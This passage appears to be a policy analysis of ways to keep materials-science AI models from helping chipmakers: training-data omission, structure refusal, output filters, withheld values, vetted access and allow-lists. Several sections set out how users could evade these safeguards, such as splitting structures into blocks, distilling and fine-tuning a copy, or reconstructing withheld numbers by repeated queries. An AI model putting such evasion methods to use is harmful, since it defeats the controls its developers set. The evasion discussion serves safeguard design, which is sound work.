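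These tests may overstate the problem for interatomic potentials. ALIGNN describes each element by properties such as its group and electronegativity, which place an element missing from the training data near similar ones. Other models, including UMA, start from the atomic number and have to learn how each element behaves. *Advancing Universal Deep Learning for Electronic-Structure Hamiltonian Prediction of Materials* (2025) notes that a model which starts with random numbers for each element cannot generalise to an element missing from its training data. The model in that paper uses a physical description instead, and made only a tiny error on a structure containing neon, which it had not been trained on. But this was a single case, and neon hardly bonds with anything.

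Running a simulation is also harder than predicting one energy per crystal. *Challenges and Opportunities of Pretrained Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials in Heterogeneous Catalysis* warns that potentials are prone to fail in unfamiliar atomic environments, often because a simulation reaches arrangements that the training data covers poorly. A model trained without hafnium data might rank hafnium compounds correctly and still be useless for simulating how a film grows.

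However, an outsider could restore a missing element. Soyemi, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Between the Lines*, trained a potential for 12 metals, including copper and hafnium, on only 10,131 structures. They then retrained it with 1,170 structures of pure gold and tested it on gold alloys, which were not in its training data. R² was 0.99, so the model ranked the alloys well. Some of that score probably reflects the wide range of volumes in the test, because compressing any metal raises its energy sharply. The average error was 0.21 electronvolts per atom, at least ten times the level that Wood and colleagues consider useful for crystals.

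The gold experiment is also the closest available test of a subtler rule, which would keep hafnium and oxygen in the training data but leave out every structure that contains both. If oxides behaved like alloys, the potential would still rank forms of hafnium oxide well but get their energies wrong. Oxides may not behave this way, since Soyemi and colleagues have not yet tested materials with covalent bonds. A rule against combinations of three or more elements would be weaker still. Their model for the original 12 metals was trained only on pure metals and two-metal alloys, yet its average error on four-metal alloys was 0.06 electronvolts per atom.

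More data can make a model's predictions for a restored element accurate. *Expanding Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials to 97 Elements Towards Nuclear Applications* (2026) used a limited dataset of heavy-element compounds to extend a universal potential to 97 elements. The new version was also more accurate than its predecessor on ordinary crystals.

### Leaving out whole datasets

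None of UMA's five datasets is specifically about chips, so a developer who wants to leave one out has to choose among broad fields.

| Dataset left out | Structures | Elements | Chip work affected | Other science lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inorganic crystals | 101 million | 89 | Channels, insulators, wiring | Batteries, solar cells, magnets |
| Molecules | 76 million | 83 | Gases for ALD, light-sensitive films | Drugs, battery electrolytes |
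| Catalysts | 229 million | 56 | Reactions on surfaces during ALD | Fuels, chemical manufacturing |
| Molecular crystals | 25 million | 12 | Very little | Solid forms of drugs |
| Metal-organic frameworks | 29 million | 70 | Very little | Carbon capture |

Leaving out data on inorganic crystals would affect predictions about silicon channels, gallium nitride transistors, hafnium oxide insulators and copper wiring. It would also remove most of the reason for having a materials AI. Some chip knowledge would remain because the catalyst data includes copper surfaces.

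Leaving molecules out of the training data would be a more selective way to block a model's use for ALD. Kim and colleagues tested SevenNet-Omni on inhibitors, molecules that chipmakers use to stop a film from growing on one surface while it grows on another. They compared its predictions with 78 DFT results for silicon-containing inhibitors on silicon dioxide and silicon nitride. SevenNet-Omni was substantially more accurate than a model with the same architecture trained only on crystals.

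However, two crystal-only potentials, eSEN and ORB, also did well. Kim, You and colleagues (2025), in an earlier version of the paper, explain that the test compares the energy of a molecule resting loosely on the surface with its energy after it has bonded. Any error in the energy of the molecule itself appears in both and cancels out. A chip engineer could therefore get useful answers to this question from a model trained without a molecular dataset. eSEN also matched SevenNet-Omni on the energy needed to twist small molecules, and Kim and colleagues have no explanation for this.

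UMA would be somewhat easier to divide by field than SevenNet-Omni. Its errors on metal surfaces were much larger with the crystal settings than with the catalyst settings, which suggests that little of what it learned from catalyst data carries over to its predictions for crystals. Designers of these models regard this separation as a defect, so a boundary that relied on it would probably weaken with each new model.

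The 2026 update to UMA includes a cleaner test of leaving data out. Wood and colleagues trained two models that differed only in whether they had extra data on isolated pairs of atoms. At the crystal settings, the energy error for such pairs was 129 meV without the extra data and 38 meV with it. At the molecule settings, the error was 2,430 meV without the data and 60 meV with it. The same omission can therefore make predictions for these pairs moderately worse at one group of settings and useless at another, so a developer would have to measure the effect on chip materials directly.

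A developer could leave out one type of crystal structure, such as silicon's, instead of a whole dataset. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this would achieve very little. ALIGNN scored above 0.95 every time they left out a whole symmetry class, probably because crystals with different symmetries can still be very similar. When they instead left out groups of crystals with similar structures, it scored above 0.95 on all but one group, where it scored 0.86.

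### Refusing certain structures

A developer that runs the potential on its own servers can check every structure before calculating anything. *Active rejection enables reliable generalization of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes this kind of decision, although it rejects structures because the predictions would be unreliable. Several potentials predict the energy and forces of each structure, and a small classifier uses the structure and the amount of disagreement between the predictions to either accept the most trustworthy prediction or reject the structure. The best version accepted 77% of structures, and 93% of the accepted predictions met the accuracy standard.

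Luo and colleagues could train their classifier on about 18,000 structures because DFT showed which predictions were accurate. No calculation shows whether a structure is compute-relevant, so people would have to label the examples or write rules. Rules for the four elements might look like this:

- **Silicon:** refuse a thin silicon channel surrounded by an insulator and a metal gate. This blocks simulations of whole transistors and also affects some sensors. Refusing every contact between silicon and silicon dioxide would block more chip work, but solar cells contain the same contact.
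- **Gallium:** refuse layers of gallium nitride and aluminium gallium nitride. This blocks work on power and radio transistors, along with much LED research.
- **Hafnium:** refuse hafnium oxide in contact with silicon. This blocks work on gate insulators and costs little other science, because most optical coatings are on glass.
- **Copper:** refuse copper lines a few nanometres wide inside an insulator. This blocks wiring simulations and leaves most catalyst research alone.

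The hafnium rule seems the best of these, and it is much cheaper than removing hafnium from the training data. It still misses any calculation on pure hafnium oxide. For example, an engineer who wants to make ferroelectric memory needs to compare the energies of the oxide's ferroelectric and ordinary forms, and can calculate both without any silicon.

Users could also evade a rule by splitting a structure into pieces. The force on an atom depends only on its surroundings. In the small UMA model, information passes through four layers and travels at most 6 ångströms in each, so atoms more than 24 ångströms apart have almost no effect on each other's predicted forces. A user could cut a transistor into overlapping blocks, submit them separately and keep only the forces near the middle of each. No block would contain the whole transistor, so the silicon rule would fail. The hafnium rule would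 be harder to evade, because any block that gives accurate forces where the two materials meet must contain both.

Refusing requests does nothing if users can download the model and run it without the check. Meta already lets people download UMA, under a licence with some limits on use. Keeping a potential on a server only partly solves the problem. A user could collect the model's predictions for permitted structures, train a small copy on them, as Zhou, Qiu and colleagues did with larger potentials, and then fine-tune the copy on DFT results for the refused structures. Wong and Yang (2026), in *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and Its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning worked much better in several rounds, with new data from the improved model each time. This takes skill and computing time, which a large chipmaker has in plenty.

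## Screening answers before they are released

A developer that runs a materials AI on its own servers can leave the training data unchanged and use an output filter, which checks each answer and blocks some before release. Unlike a boundary in the training data, an output filter is quick to correct.

The simplest output filter blocks answers about chips. Policy researchers have built software that identifies scientific papers about chips and have measured its error rate.

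### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe how well a filter works:

- **Precision** is the share of blocked answers that deserved to be blocked: caught / (caught + wrongly blocked).
- **Recall** is the share of the answers deserving to be blocked that the filter actually blocks: caught / (caught + missed).

A filter that blocks everything has perfect recall but poor precision, while one that blocks only answers containing the phrase "extreme-ultraviolet lithography" has nearly perfect precision but very poor recall. Most filters have an adjustable threshold, and moving it usually improves one measure and worsens the other.

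### A published classifier for chip papers

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University wanted to count the world's research papers on chips. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) explains why the usual methods suit such a topic badly. Standard subject lists follow university disciplines, and research on chips spans several of them. Keyword searches take a long time to write and become outdated as the vocabulary changes. Groups of papers that cite each other do not match topics neatly. They would also be useless for an output filter, because nobody has cited a new answer yet.

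CSET used a language model instead. ETO's *Documentation* describes the current procedure (ETO is the Emerging Technology Observatory, CSET's public data site):

1. A program compares each paper with Wikipedia articles on 19 disciplines and picks the three closest. The paper goes forward only if these include chemistry, engineering, physics or materials science.
2. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reads the title and abstract and writes a one-sentence summary of the motivation, the problem and the methods.
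3. The same model reads the summary and labels the paper as relevant to the development of language models, to chip design and fabrication, or to neither.

The team labelled a small set of papers by hand while writing the prompts, and a larger random sample to test the prompts. Nobody trained the model on labelled examples.

The classifier labelled 1,198,381 papers published since 2010 as chip papers, with a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.73. If those scores hold for the whole collection, about 168,000 of these papers are not about chips, and the classifier missed about 381,000 that are. The same method did better on papers about developing language models, with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 1.0. Chips may be harder to recognise, but papers on language models are rare, so the perfect recall may depend on a few examples.

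These scores are best treated as a baseline, because a current model would probably follow the same instructions more accurately. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a small, cheap model even in 2024, though ETO's documentation still listed it after an October 2025 update.

However, an answer from a materials AI differs from an abstract in ways that a better model would not fix. The summary in step 2 covers the motivation but not the results. For the high-permittivity hafnium oxide in the earlier table, where the user mentioned capacitors, a summary would probably describe a calculation aimed at better capacitors and omit the dielectric constant, so the label would be "neither". An abstract also states a motivation, whereas a user of a materials AI may ask for a number without giving a reason.

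Some outputs, such as crystal structures and tables of forces, contain nothing to summarise. According to ETO's *Documentation* for its public dataset of labels, the chip label is blank for any paper that the model did not process, such as one with no English title or abstract. A project that counts papers can tolerate blanks, but an output filter has to release or block each answer. If it releases whatever it cannot label, all of these outputs get through, and if it blocks them, a specialised physics model becomes useless.

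### The classifier applied to 1,000 answers

Suppose a materials AI gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them about chips, and the filter performs as well on these answers as CSET's classifier did on papers. A recall of 0.73 means the filter catches 73 of the chip answers and misses 27. A precision of 0.86 means those 73 are 86% of everything it blocks, so it blocks 85 answers, 12 of them wrongly.

Those 12 mistakes are 1.3% of the 900 answers on other subjects. At a battery laboratory, only 10 answers in 1,000 might be about chips. With the same error rates, the filter would catch about 7 of them and wrongly block about 13 others, so its precision would drop to 36%. Because precision depends on the mix of answers, a precision figure means little unless that mix is also given.

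Suppose that 300 of the 900 other answers would help chipmakers without being about chips. They might include the oxide for capacitors, a crystal that conducts heat unusually well, or a better mirror for an X-ray telescope. If all 100 chip answers are useful too, chipmakers could use 400 of the 1,000. If the filter's 12 mistakes are spread evenly over the 900 other answers, 4 of them affect useful answers. The filter therefore blocks 77 of the 400, or 19%.

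Precision rises from 86% to 91% in this version because 4 of the 12 blocks that looked like mistakes turn out to be justified. A developer who inspected only the blocked answers would conclude that the filter was working well, even though four-fifths of the useful answers were still being released.

A more accurate classifier hardly helps. The table shows how the share of useful answers blocked varies with how many of them are about something other than chips.

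| Useful answers not about chips | Filter with CSET's scores | Perfect topic filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 73% | 100% |
| 50 | 49% | 67% |
| 100 | 37% | 50% |
| 300 | 19% | 25% |
| 600 | 12% | 14% |

The main weakness of this kind of filter is the gap between an answer's topic and its usefulness. With 300 such answers, fixing every classification error would raise the share blocked by only six percentage points.

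The figure of 300 is an assumption, and the true number depends heavily on who uses the AI. The developer could measure it fairly easily by giving chip engineers a random sample of the released answers and asking which ones they would act on. A sample of blocked answers would not reveal the problem.

An answer can also be about chips but have no practical use. Zachary Arnold, ETO's lead analyst, told *Nature* that the chip papers mainly covered emerging technology rather than commercial advances, according to The Star's *Chinese universities are dominating global research on chips, US report says* (2025). Many of the large, fast-growing groups of papers in ETO's *Hot topics in chip design and fabrication research* concern alternatives to conventional silicon chips, including neuromorphic computing (hardware loosely modelled on the brain) and photonics, which uses light to carry signals. Some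 of this work may never reach a factory. If half of the 100 chip answers were of no practical use, the filter would block only about 12% of the useful answers, and more than half of its blocks would serve no purpose.

### Asking about usefulness directly

The developer could ask a language model whether a chipmaker would benefit from an answer, rather than whether the answer is about chips. This is harder to judge, because it requires the kind of prediction that most experts got wrong for atomic layer deposition and EUV mirrors.

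Suppose anyway that a usefulness filter reached the same precision and recall as CSET's topic classifier:

| Out of 1,000 answers | Topic filter | Perfect topic filter | Usefulness filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Useful answers blocked (of 400) | 77 | 100 | 292 |
| Useful answers released | 323 | 300 | 108 |
| Answers on other subjects blocked (of 900) | 12 | 0 | 267 |

The usefulness filter stops nearly four times as much, but it also blocks 267 of the answers that are not about chips, or 30%. Only 48 of these are errors. The other 219 were correctly blocked because they would have helped chipmakers, but the people who asked for them still go without. The engineer designing a capacitor loses the oxide even if the filter is right that it would be useful in transistors. Precision is therefore a poor measure of how much the filter hinders other research, because it counts these losses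 as successes.

A developer could reduce the drawbacks of screening by blocking only answers that would help chipmakers a great deal, such as a record value for a property that chips depend on. This would suit a boundary meant to slow chipmaking, because a few discoveries probably account for most of the benefit to chipmakers. But these are often the discoveries that other fields want most.

### How much the chip label can change

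A topic filter also depends on a stable label, and the chip label has not been stable. According to ETO's *The state of global chip research*, several of the ten most-cited chip papers from 2018 to 2023 are about two-dimensional materials used in semiconductors, such as graphene and MXenes. Both materials also have uses in batteries and sensors, so a filter built on this label could easily block the MXene gas sensor in the earlier table.

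The number of papers with the label has changed much more than the research could have. The table compares ETO's figures for 2018 to 2023, as Asia Times reported them, with ETO's later figures for 2019 to 2024. The two periods share five of their six years.

| Country | 2018–2023, earlier data | 2019–2024, later data | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 160,852 | 20,786 | −87% |
| United States | 71,688 | 12,187 | −83% |
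| India | 39,709 | 11,906 | −70% |
| Japan | 30,401 | 5,264 | −83% |
| South Korea | 28,345 | 3,188 | −89% |

The world total fell from about 475,000 papers to roughly 95,000, the latter estimated from China's 22% share in the later data. The conclusions also changed. China published more chip papers than the next three countries combined in the earlier data, but fewer in the later data. The field grew by 8% in five years in the earlier data, while output shrank in all ten leading countries in the later data.

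ETO has not explained the drop. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* lists three changes that it made to its collection of papers in October 2025, and two of them can be ruled out as the main cause:

- ETO stopped using the Web of Science database. This removed about 7% of all papers, fairly evenly across regions and fields, which is far too few.
- ETO corrected many authors' affiliations, which lowered some countries' counts. This cannot account for a fall in the world total, because that total includes papers with no known country.
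- ETO updated the model that assigns research fields. Disciplines determine which papers reach the language model, so a change in how ETO assigns them could matter a great deal. But ETO does not report what effect the update had on chip papers.

Neither this announcement nor ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, which introduced the 2019–2024 figures, mentions chips. The drop in average citations per paper, from 14.8 to 2.5 for China and from 17.6 to 3.9 for the United States, may be a clue. Unless ETO's citation data also changed, the papers that lost the label were cited much more than those that kept it.

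Other organisations' counts differ just as widely:

| Count | Papers per year |
| --- | --- |
| ETO, later data | about 16,000 |
| ETO, earlier data | about 79,000 |
| National Science Board | 91,631 (2023) |
| CAS | about 220,000 |

*Semiconductor Research Publication Output and International Collaboration* (2025), from the US National Science Board, covers papers that match any of 89 concepts with "semiconductors" in the name. The board chose this method partly to leave out papers in which semiconductors have only a minor role, but those are the most important papers to find when drawing a boundary based on usefulness. The widest count comes from CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society, which analysed nearly 1.1 million journal publications on microelectronics from 2020 to 2024. These counts measure somewhat different subjects, so none is simply wrong, but a rule to "block chip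 research" could cover more than ten times as many papers under one of these definitions as under another.

A fivefold change matters more in an output filter than on a statistics website, because it could mean that 85 blocked answers became 17 after a software update, with no change to the written definition. A developer can guard against this by keeping a fixed set of hand-labelled answers and running the filter on it after every update. When CSET researchers independently labelled 256 papers as relevant or not to AI safety, another topic with unclear boundaries, they agreed on only 75%. A test set for chips should therefore have several labellers and a record of the disputed cases. Otherwise the developer will not know whether a falling score reflects a worse filter or disagreement about the labels.

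### Withholding numbers and rankings

Interatomic potentials and crystal generators mostly return numbers and structures. A filter can compare these with set ranges, much as the property test does. For example, a developer who wants to prevent the discovery of gate insulators could withhold a material's dielectric constant when it exceeds 15 and the material's band gap exceeds 4 electronvolts.

The refusals would then identify the insulators. A user who submits 1,000 oxides and gets values for 980 learns that the other 20 meet both conditions, and those 20 are the shortlist the filter was supposed to hide. The developer could withhold another 180 values at random as decoys, but the user would then have only 200 oxides to check instead of 1,000. To keep the refusals from revealing anything, the filter would have to withhold the dielectric constant of every material.

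That would be expensive for other fields. Capacitor designers need the dielectric constant, and so do solar-cell researchers, because the correction Δ(q) in the formation energy of a charged defect depends on it. It might not even work, because users can sometimes reconstruct the number from other properties. For a simple crystal with two atoms in its repeating unit, the Lyddane-Sachs-Teller relation gives

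κ = n² (ω_L / ω_T)²

where n is the refractive index and ω_L and ω_T are the frequencies of two vibrations of the atoms, one along the direction in which the wave travels and one across it. Magnesium oxide has a refractive index of about 1.72 and a frequency ratio of about 1.79. The formula gives a dielectric constant of 9.5, and the measured value is about 9.8. An optics researcher could reasonably ask for the refractive index, and someone studying heat flow could ask for the vibrations. In general, answers that are harmless separately can be combined into one that is not.

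Making the number less exact offers little more protection:

- **Ranges:** if the AI only reports whether the dielectric constant is above a value that the user picks, each question halves the uncertainty. Seven questions narrow a range from 0 to 100 down to less than 1.
- **Random errors:** if the AI adds a new random error each time, the user can ask repeatedly and take the average. A hundred answers reduce the typical error to a tenth. Using the same error every time prevents this, but it misleads everyone else who relies on the number.
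- **Rankings without scores:** the user can add materials with known values to the list. A candidate that ranks between hafnium oxide, at about 20, and titanium dioxide, at about 80 or more, is clearly worth testing as a high-permittivity material.
- **Shuffled shortlists:** if the AI reduces 10,000 candidates to the best 20 and hides their order, the user has to test 20 materials instead of one. The AI has still saved the user 9,980 tests.

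Withholding a number is useful roughly to the extent that the user would struggle to get it elsewhere. Hiding the dielectric constant of a small crystal causes only a short delay, because a user who has the structure can calculate it with DFT. Numbers that depend on long simulations or factory measurements are much harder to replace. The resistivity of a new metal in wires 5 nanometres wide is a better candidate for withholding, because the user would need a demanding calculation or a laboratory that can make such wires. This resistivity value also has fewer uses outside chips.

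A developer could hide a crystal generator's structures instead of their properties, but that would leave the user with nothing to make.

### Refusals of legitimate science

Existing safety filters for language models can have very low overall refusal rates. In January 2025 Anthropic reported that filters aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons raised its model's refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points. A version it described a year later refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

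These averages are less reassuring for researchers in neighbouring fields. Most conversations with a general chatbot have nothing to do with chemistry or biology, so a filter is unlikely to make mistakes on them. If legitimate work close to the blocked subject made up 0.1% of all traffic, a refusal rate of 0.05% could mean that the filter refused half of that work, or that its refusals were spread thinly over every subject and did little harm.

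A materials AI has no such unrelated traffic, because nearly all of its users work on something close to chips. The 12 wrongly blocked answers in the earlier example are a small loss if they are spread over 900. If all 12 were among 60 answers about silicon solar cells, where errors are likely to cluster, the filter would block a fifth of those answers. Researchers may also stop asking about subjects that often trigger refusals, and that loss would not appear in any count of blocked answers.

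The weapons filters also have an easier task because much of the information they block is dangerous in itself and has few ordinary uses, so a chemist can usually do without it. A compute-relevant result, however, is often the same result that a solar-cell or capacitor researcher asked for. A developer can reduce mistakes by giving the filter the question as well as the answer, since "silicon nitride on a solar cell" indicates the intended use more clearly than a list of refractive indices. But the filter then has the same weakness as the purpose test, because a chip engineer can falsely say the work is for a solar cell.

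## Restricting users, purposes and late-stage chip work

A developer can avoid judging every result by deciding in advance who may use a materials AI, for what purpose, and how close to manufacturing the work may be. These rules work the same way for a language model and for an interatomic potential that returns only numbers, but they depend on facts about the users that the AI's inputs and outputs do not reveal.

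### Terms of use

Anyone can download UMA, Meta's universal interatomic potential, by giving a full legal name, date of birth and organisation and accepting the *FAIR Chemistry License v1* (2025). The licence allows commercial use and modification. It prohibits "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications", along with espionage, illegal drugs and the operation of critical infrastructure. No clause mentions chips, so a chipmaker can openly use UMA to look for gate insulators.

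Meta does not offer UMA in China, Russia or Belarus. This restriction does little to keep UMA from contributing to AI, because factories in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States make the most advanced chips.

A clause against developing materials for processors would be easy to write but hard to enforce. Meta says it does not process any information about how people use UMA, so it would have to learn of a violation from an informant or a publication. Researchers who publish work done with UMA must acknowledge it, so a paper on chip wiring could reveal a violation, but chipmakers keep much of their work secret. If Meta did find a violation, it could end the licence, and the user would then have to delete the model but would still know what they had learned from it, such as which gate insulator to make.

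A clear clause would probably still deter large chipmakers from using UMA openly, since they have reputations to protect and lawyers to advise them. But they could train their own potential instead, because the five datasets behind UMA are also public.

An organisation that runs the model on its own servers has more power over users. Biohub's *Acceptable Use Policy* allows the research organisation to monitor use of its services, investigate violations and cut off access. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of Claude, the company said, could support the development of biological weapons.

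### Vetted access

A host can also check users before admitting them. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, to approved US organisations in April 2026 and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), applicants must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment.

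OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of approval. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as reviewing papers and planning experiments, with stricter monitoring. The Research tier offers stronger models for frontier biology and requires a separate review.

A related programme covers biological work with OpenAI's general models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires customers to use their access only for the activities described in their approved application. They must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and OpenAI can suspend their access whenever it considers it necessary.

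Anthropic does the same for computer security. Its generally available models block most security work, but *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) offers qualifying professionals three levels of access with fewer blocks. OpenAI, which also vets applicants to its security programme, says on the application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, that it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

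These programmes try to separate legitimate users from malicious ones, which is the wrong distinction for chips. A chipmaker does legitimate research, probably has better security than most universities, and could meet all three of OpenAI's conditions. A programme meant to restrict chip work would have to turn away respectable applicants because of what they make. Even that rule would be hard to apply to a group like Samsung, whose companies make both chips and batteries.

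#### A university with solar cells and transistors

Suppose a university applies for access to a materials AI. One of its laboratories works on solar cells and another on transistors, and they share a clean room and an ALD reactor. The developer could approve applicants at three levels:

- **The whole university:** the transistor laboratory gets the AI too, so the vetting achieves almost nothing.
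- **One laboratory:** only the solar researchers get accounts. OpenAI already works roughly this way, warning that a university email address does not extend an approval to every department or laboratory. The weakness is that a student can carry an answer down the corridor.
- **One project:** the application names the solar project, and the developer checks the laboratory's questions against it. This also covers a professor who works on both subjects, but someone has to read the questions.

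Approving one laboratory at a time seems the most practical approach. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a simple way to do this, although for discounted subscriptions rather than restricted capabilities. Anthropic verifies the head of a laboratory, who then adds the other researchers.

The developer would also need to know what each laboratory studies. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* requires applicants to have published in an eligible field within the past three years, but the fields are as broad as "Chemistry and Materials", "Engineering" and "Physics", so solar and transistor researchers would qualify under the same headings. To tell them apart, a reviewer would have to read their publication lists and ask who pays for the work, because a chip company may fund research on insulating films in a solar laboratory.

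It is best to record users' fields from the start. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Anthropic cut off all users because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. A developer with no record of its users' fields would have the same problem if it suddenly had to exclude transistor research.

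Even perfect vetting would leave a large gap, because an honest solar researcher can still produce an insulating film that a chipmaker can use.

### An allow-list for battery electrolytes

An allow-list reverses the usual rule, so the AI refuses everything except the kinds of question on the list. OpenAI's approved applications are a loose version that limits each customer to stated purposes. A stricter version would limit what anyone can ask.

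An AI could be limited to answering questions about liquid electrolytes for batteries. The user would fill in a form, choosing a lithium or sodium salt, a water-free solvent, and up to two additives. The AI would return the mixture's ionic conductivity, its viscosity, and the range of voltages over which it remains stable. The form would have no free-text box and would not accept silicon or hafnium.

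The main advantage is that the designer doesn't have to predict what chipmakers will want. A list of forbidden materials written in 1980 would have left out hafnium oxide, but this form would block it even if nobody had thought about transistors. Lying about purpose doesn't help a user, since every permitted question is about a battery electrolyte. Batteries are a good choice of field because few battery patents lead to semiconductor patents.

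Some overlap remains, so the wording of the list matters. Chipmakers deposit copper wiring from a liquid electrolyte, with small amounts of organic additives that make the copper fill narrow trenches from the bottom up. An AI for "electrolytes" in general could help them choose the additives. Restricting the form to lithium and sodium salts in solvents without water excludes the copper baths, which are water-based.

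The allow-list would greatly restrict scientific research. It would stop seven of the eight results used earlier to compare simple tests: the three chip results, the gallium nitride calculation, the solar film, the catalyst and the gas sensor. The eighth, a study of lithium ions moving through the layer beside a battery's electrolyte, would need an extra entry on the form. Battery researchers would also lose a good deal of help, because an electrolyte has to work with particular electrodes, which the AI could not help design. Many laboratories coat electrodes with alumina by ALD, so work on those electrodes would again involve the AI with a chip material.

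Developers would also face constant pressure to lengthen the allow-list. Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a revised filter later reduced biology-related blocks by about 85% in the company's tests, though it still blocked professional biology research. Anthropic had planned to narrow the block, so this was not a failure. An allow-list could grow in the same way through additions that each look reasonable, with catalysts added one year and solar absorbers the next, until it covered silicon surfaces.

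### What chipmaking needs that other fields mostly do not

A line late in development would let the AI help with basic properties and new compounds, and refuse help with turning them into chips. This keeps much more science than an allow-list, because the later work differs more from field to field:

| Requirement | In a chip | In other products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dimensions | Lines and holes tens of nanometres across or less, each in an exact position | Catalyst particles can be as small, but their positions are mostly random |
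| Purity | Fewer than about 10¹⁰ stray metal atoms per square centimetre of wafer, or one for every 70,000 surface atoms | Batteries and most catalysts tolerate far more |
| Temperature | About 400 °C at most once the wiring is in place | Solar factories briefly heat many cells to over 700 °C, and battery makers bake cathode powders at similar temperatures |
| Process integration | Hundreds of steps that must not damage each other's work | Often a few dozen steps or fewer |
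| Yield | One badly placed defect can ruin a chip | A solar panel with many small defects loses only a little power |

Camera sensors are the main exception, since they need nearly everything on the list. Thickness alone would be a poor criterion, because solar cells also use films a few nanometres thick.

The importance of yield follows from a simple formula. If fatal defects fall at random, the share of chips with none is

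Y = exp(−AD)

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of fatal defects per unit area. A large AI chip covers about 8 square centimetres. With 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre, 45% of the chips are perfect. If a new material adds another 0.1, the figure falls to 20%. Chipmakers can save some faulty chips by switching off the damaged part, but a material that looked excellent in a calculation could still lose them money.

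#### Copper and ruthenium in a narrow wire

Wiring shows why early predictions are incomplete. Semiconductor Engineering notes that properties such as resistivity often change as parts get smaller. An electron in copper travels about 39 nanometres between collisions, so in a wire 10 nanometres wide it usually hits a wall first. If the walls scatter electrons in random directions, a rough estimate of the resistivity is

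ρ = ρ₀ (1 + 3λ / 8d)

where ρ₀ is the resistivity of a large piece of the metal, λ is the distance between collisions and d is the width. The table compares copper with ruthenium, in which electrons travel only about 7 nanometres between collisions. Resistivities are in microohm-centimetres.

| | Copper | Ruthenium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large piece | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Wire 10 nanometres wide | 4.2 | 9.5 |
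| Same wire, with a barrier if needed | 9.7 | 9.5 |

Copper does far better than ruthenium in the first two rows, but the two are about equal in the last, which accounts for a barrier around the copper. Chipmakers line the trench with this barrier because copper atoms drift into the surrounding insulator. The last row assumes the barrier is 2 nanometres thick on each side and carries no current, which leaves only 6 nanometres for the copper. Ruthenium can often do without a barrier. The formula understates the resistivity of very narrow copper wires and ignores electron collisions where crystal grains meet, so the real comparison may favour ruthenium more.

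ρ₀ and λ are both properties of bulk metal that DFT can provide, so a restriction covering only late-stage chip work would let the AI report them. This is a problem for the boundary, because the chip engineer could then estimate the resistivity of a narrow wire with a calculator. The restriction would still block help with the barrier, the grains and the method of filling the trench.

### Hafnium oxide from calculation to factory

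Hafnium oxide, the gate insulator that replaced silicon dioxide, took about 11 years to go from an early prediction to a product. The dates for each stage are approximate because the work overlapped.

| Stage | Period | Main work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction and first devices | 1996–2000 | Calculations of which oxides would not react with silicon, then test capacitors and transistors |
| Making the transistor work | 2000–2003 | Finding gate metals that suited the new insulator |
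| Preparing for the factory | 2003–2007 | Process integration, reliability and yield |

The 1996 calculations used published thermodynamic data, and hafnium oxide was one of several oxides that passed. By 2000, researchers had made working transistors with it.

With the usual silicon gate electrode, these transistors switched on at the wrong voltage and their carriers moved too slowly. A calculation on pure hafnium oxide would not have revealed either problem. Metal electrodes helped with both. In November 2003 Intel announced that it had found suitable metals and aimed to use them in products in 2007.

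Chipmakers heat the wafer to about 1,000 °C to activate the dopants, and with metal gates this heat changed the voltage at which the transistors switched. Intel solved this by building a temporary silicon gate, heating the wafer, and then replacing the gate with metal. The company began selling the processors on schedule in late 2007.

Suppose a new insulator took the same path, starting in 2026. Without AI, it would reach the market in 2037. An AI that replaced the entire first stage would bring this forward to 2033. If the AI also halved the remaining seven years, the insulator would arrive in 2030. Restricting AI only in the later stages would prevent three and a half years of this speed-up but allow the other four.

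The four years are an upper limit for this path, because researchers would have to build test devices even after a perfect prediction. Halving the later stages is also optimistic, because an AI could reduce the number of experiments but not the time each one takes, and a wafer needs around three months to pass through an advanced factory. Hafnium oxide was an unusually large change to the transistor, and a simpler material might be faster at every stage.

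Help in the early stages can shorten the later ones too. Semiconductor Engineering says that AI tools support experimentalists rather than replace them, by letting them examine a narrower range of candidates more closely. A chipmaker that can test only five new insulators a year gains far more from knowing which five are best than from a list of 500.

Counting years also assumes that people would have found the material anyway. Chemists already knew hafnium oxide well in 1996, but an AI might propose a compound that nobody would otherwise have considered for 20 years. Restricting only late-stage work would then let through nearly all of the benefit, even if engineers did every later step themselves.

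A line drawn late in chip development is at least fairly easy to apply. An engineer who wants help with yield has to supply measurements from patterned wafers, and few people outside chipmaking have any. An AI developer could refuse such data and decline to connect the AI to equipment in chip factories. The heat spreader mentioned earlier would skip most of these stages, so packaging materials would need a separate rule.

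### Publication by approved users

Restrictions on users stop working when a user publishes. A solar researcher with approved access can describe a new insulating film in a journal, and every chipmaker can read it. UMA's licence requires only an acknowledgement from users who publish. Patents have the same effect, because patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing.

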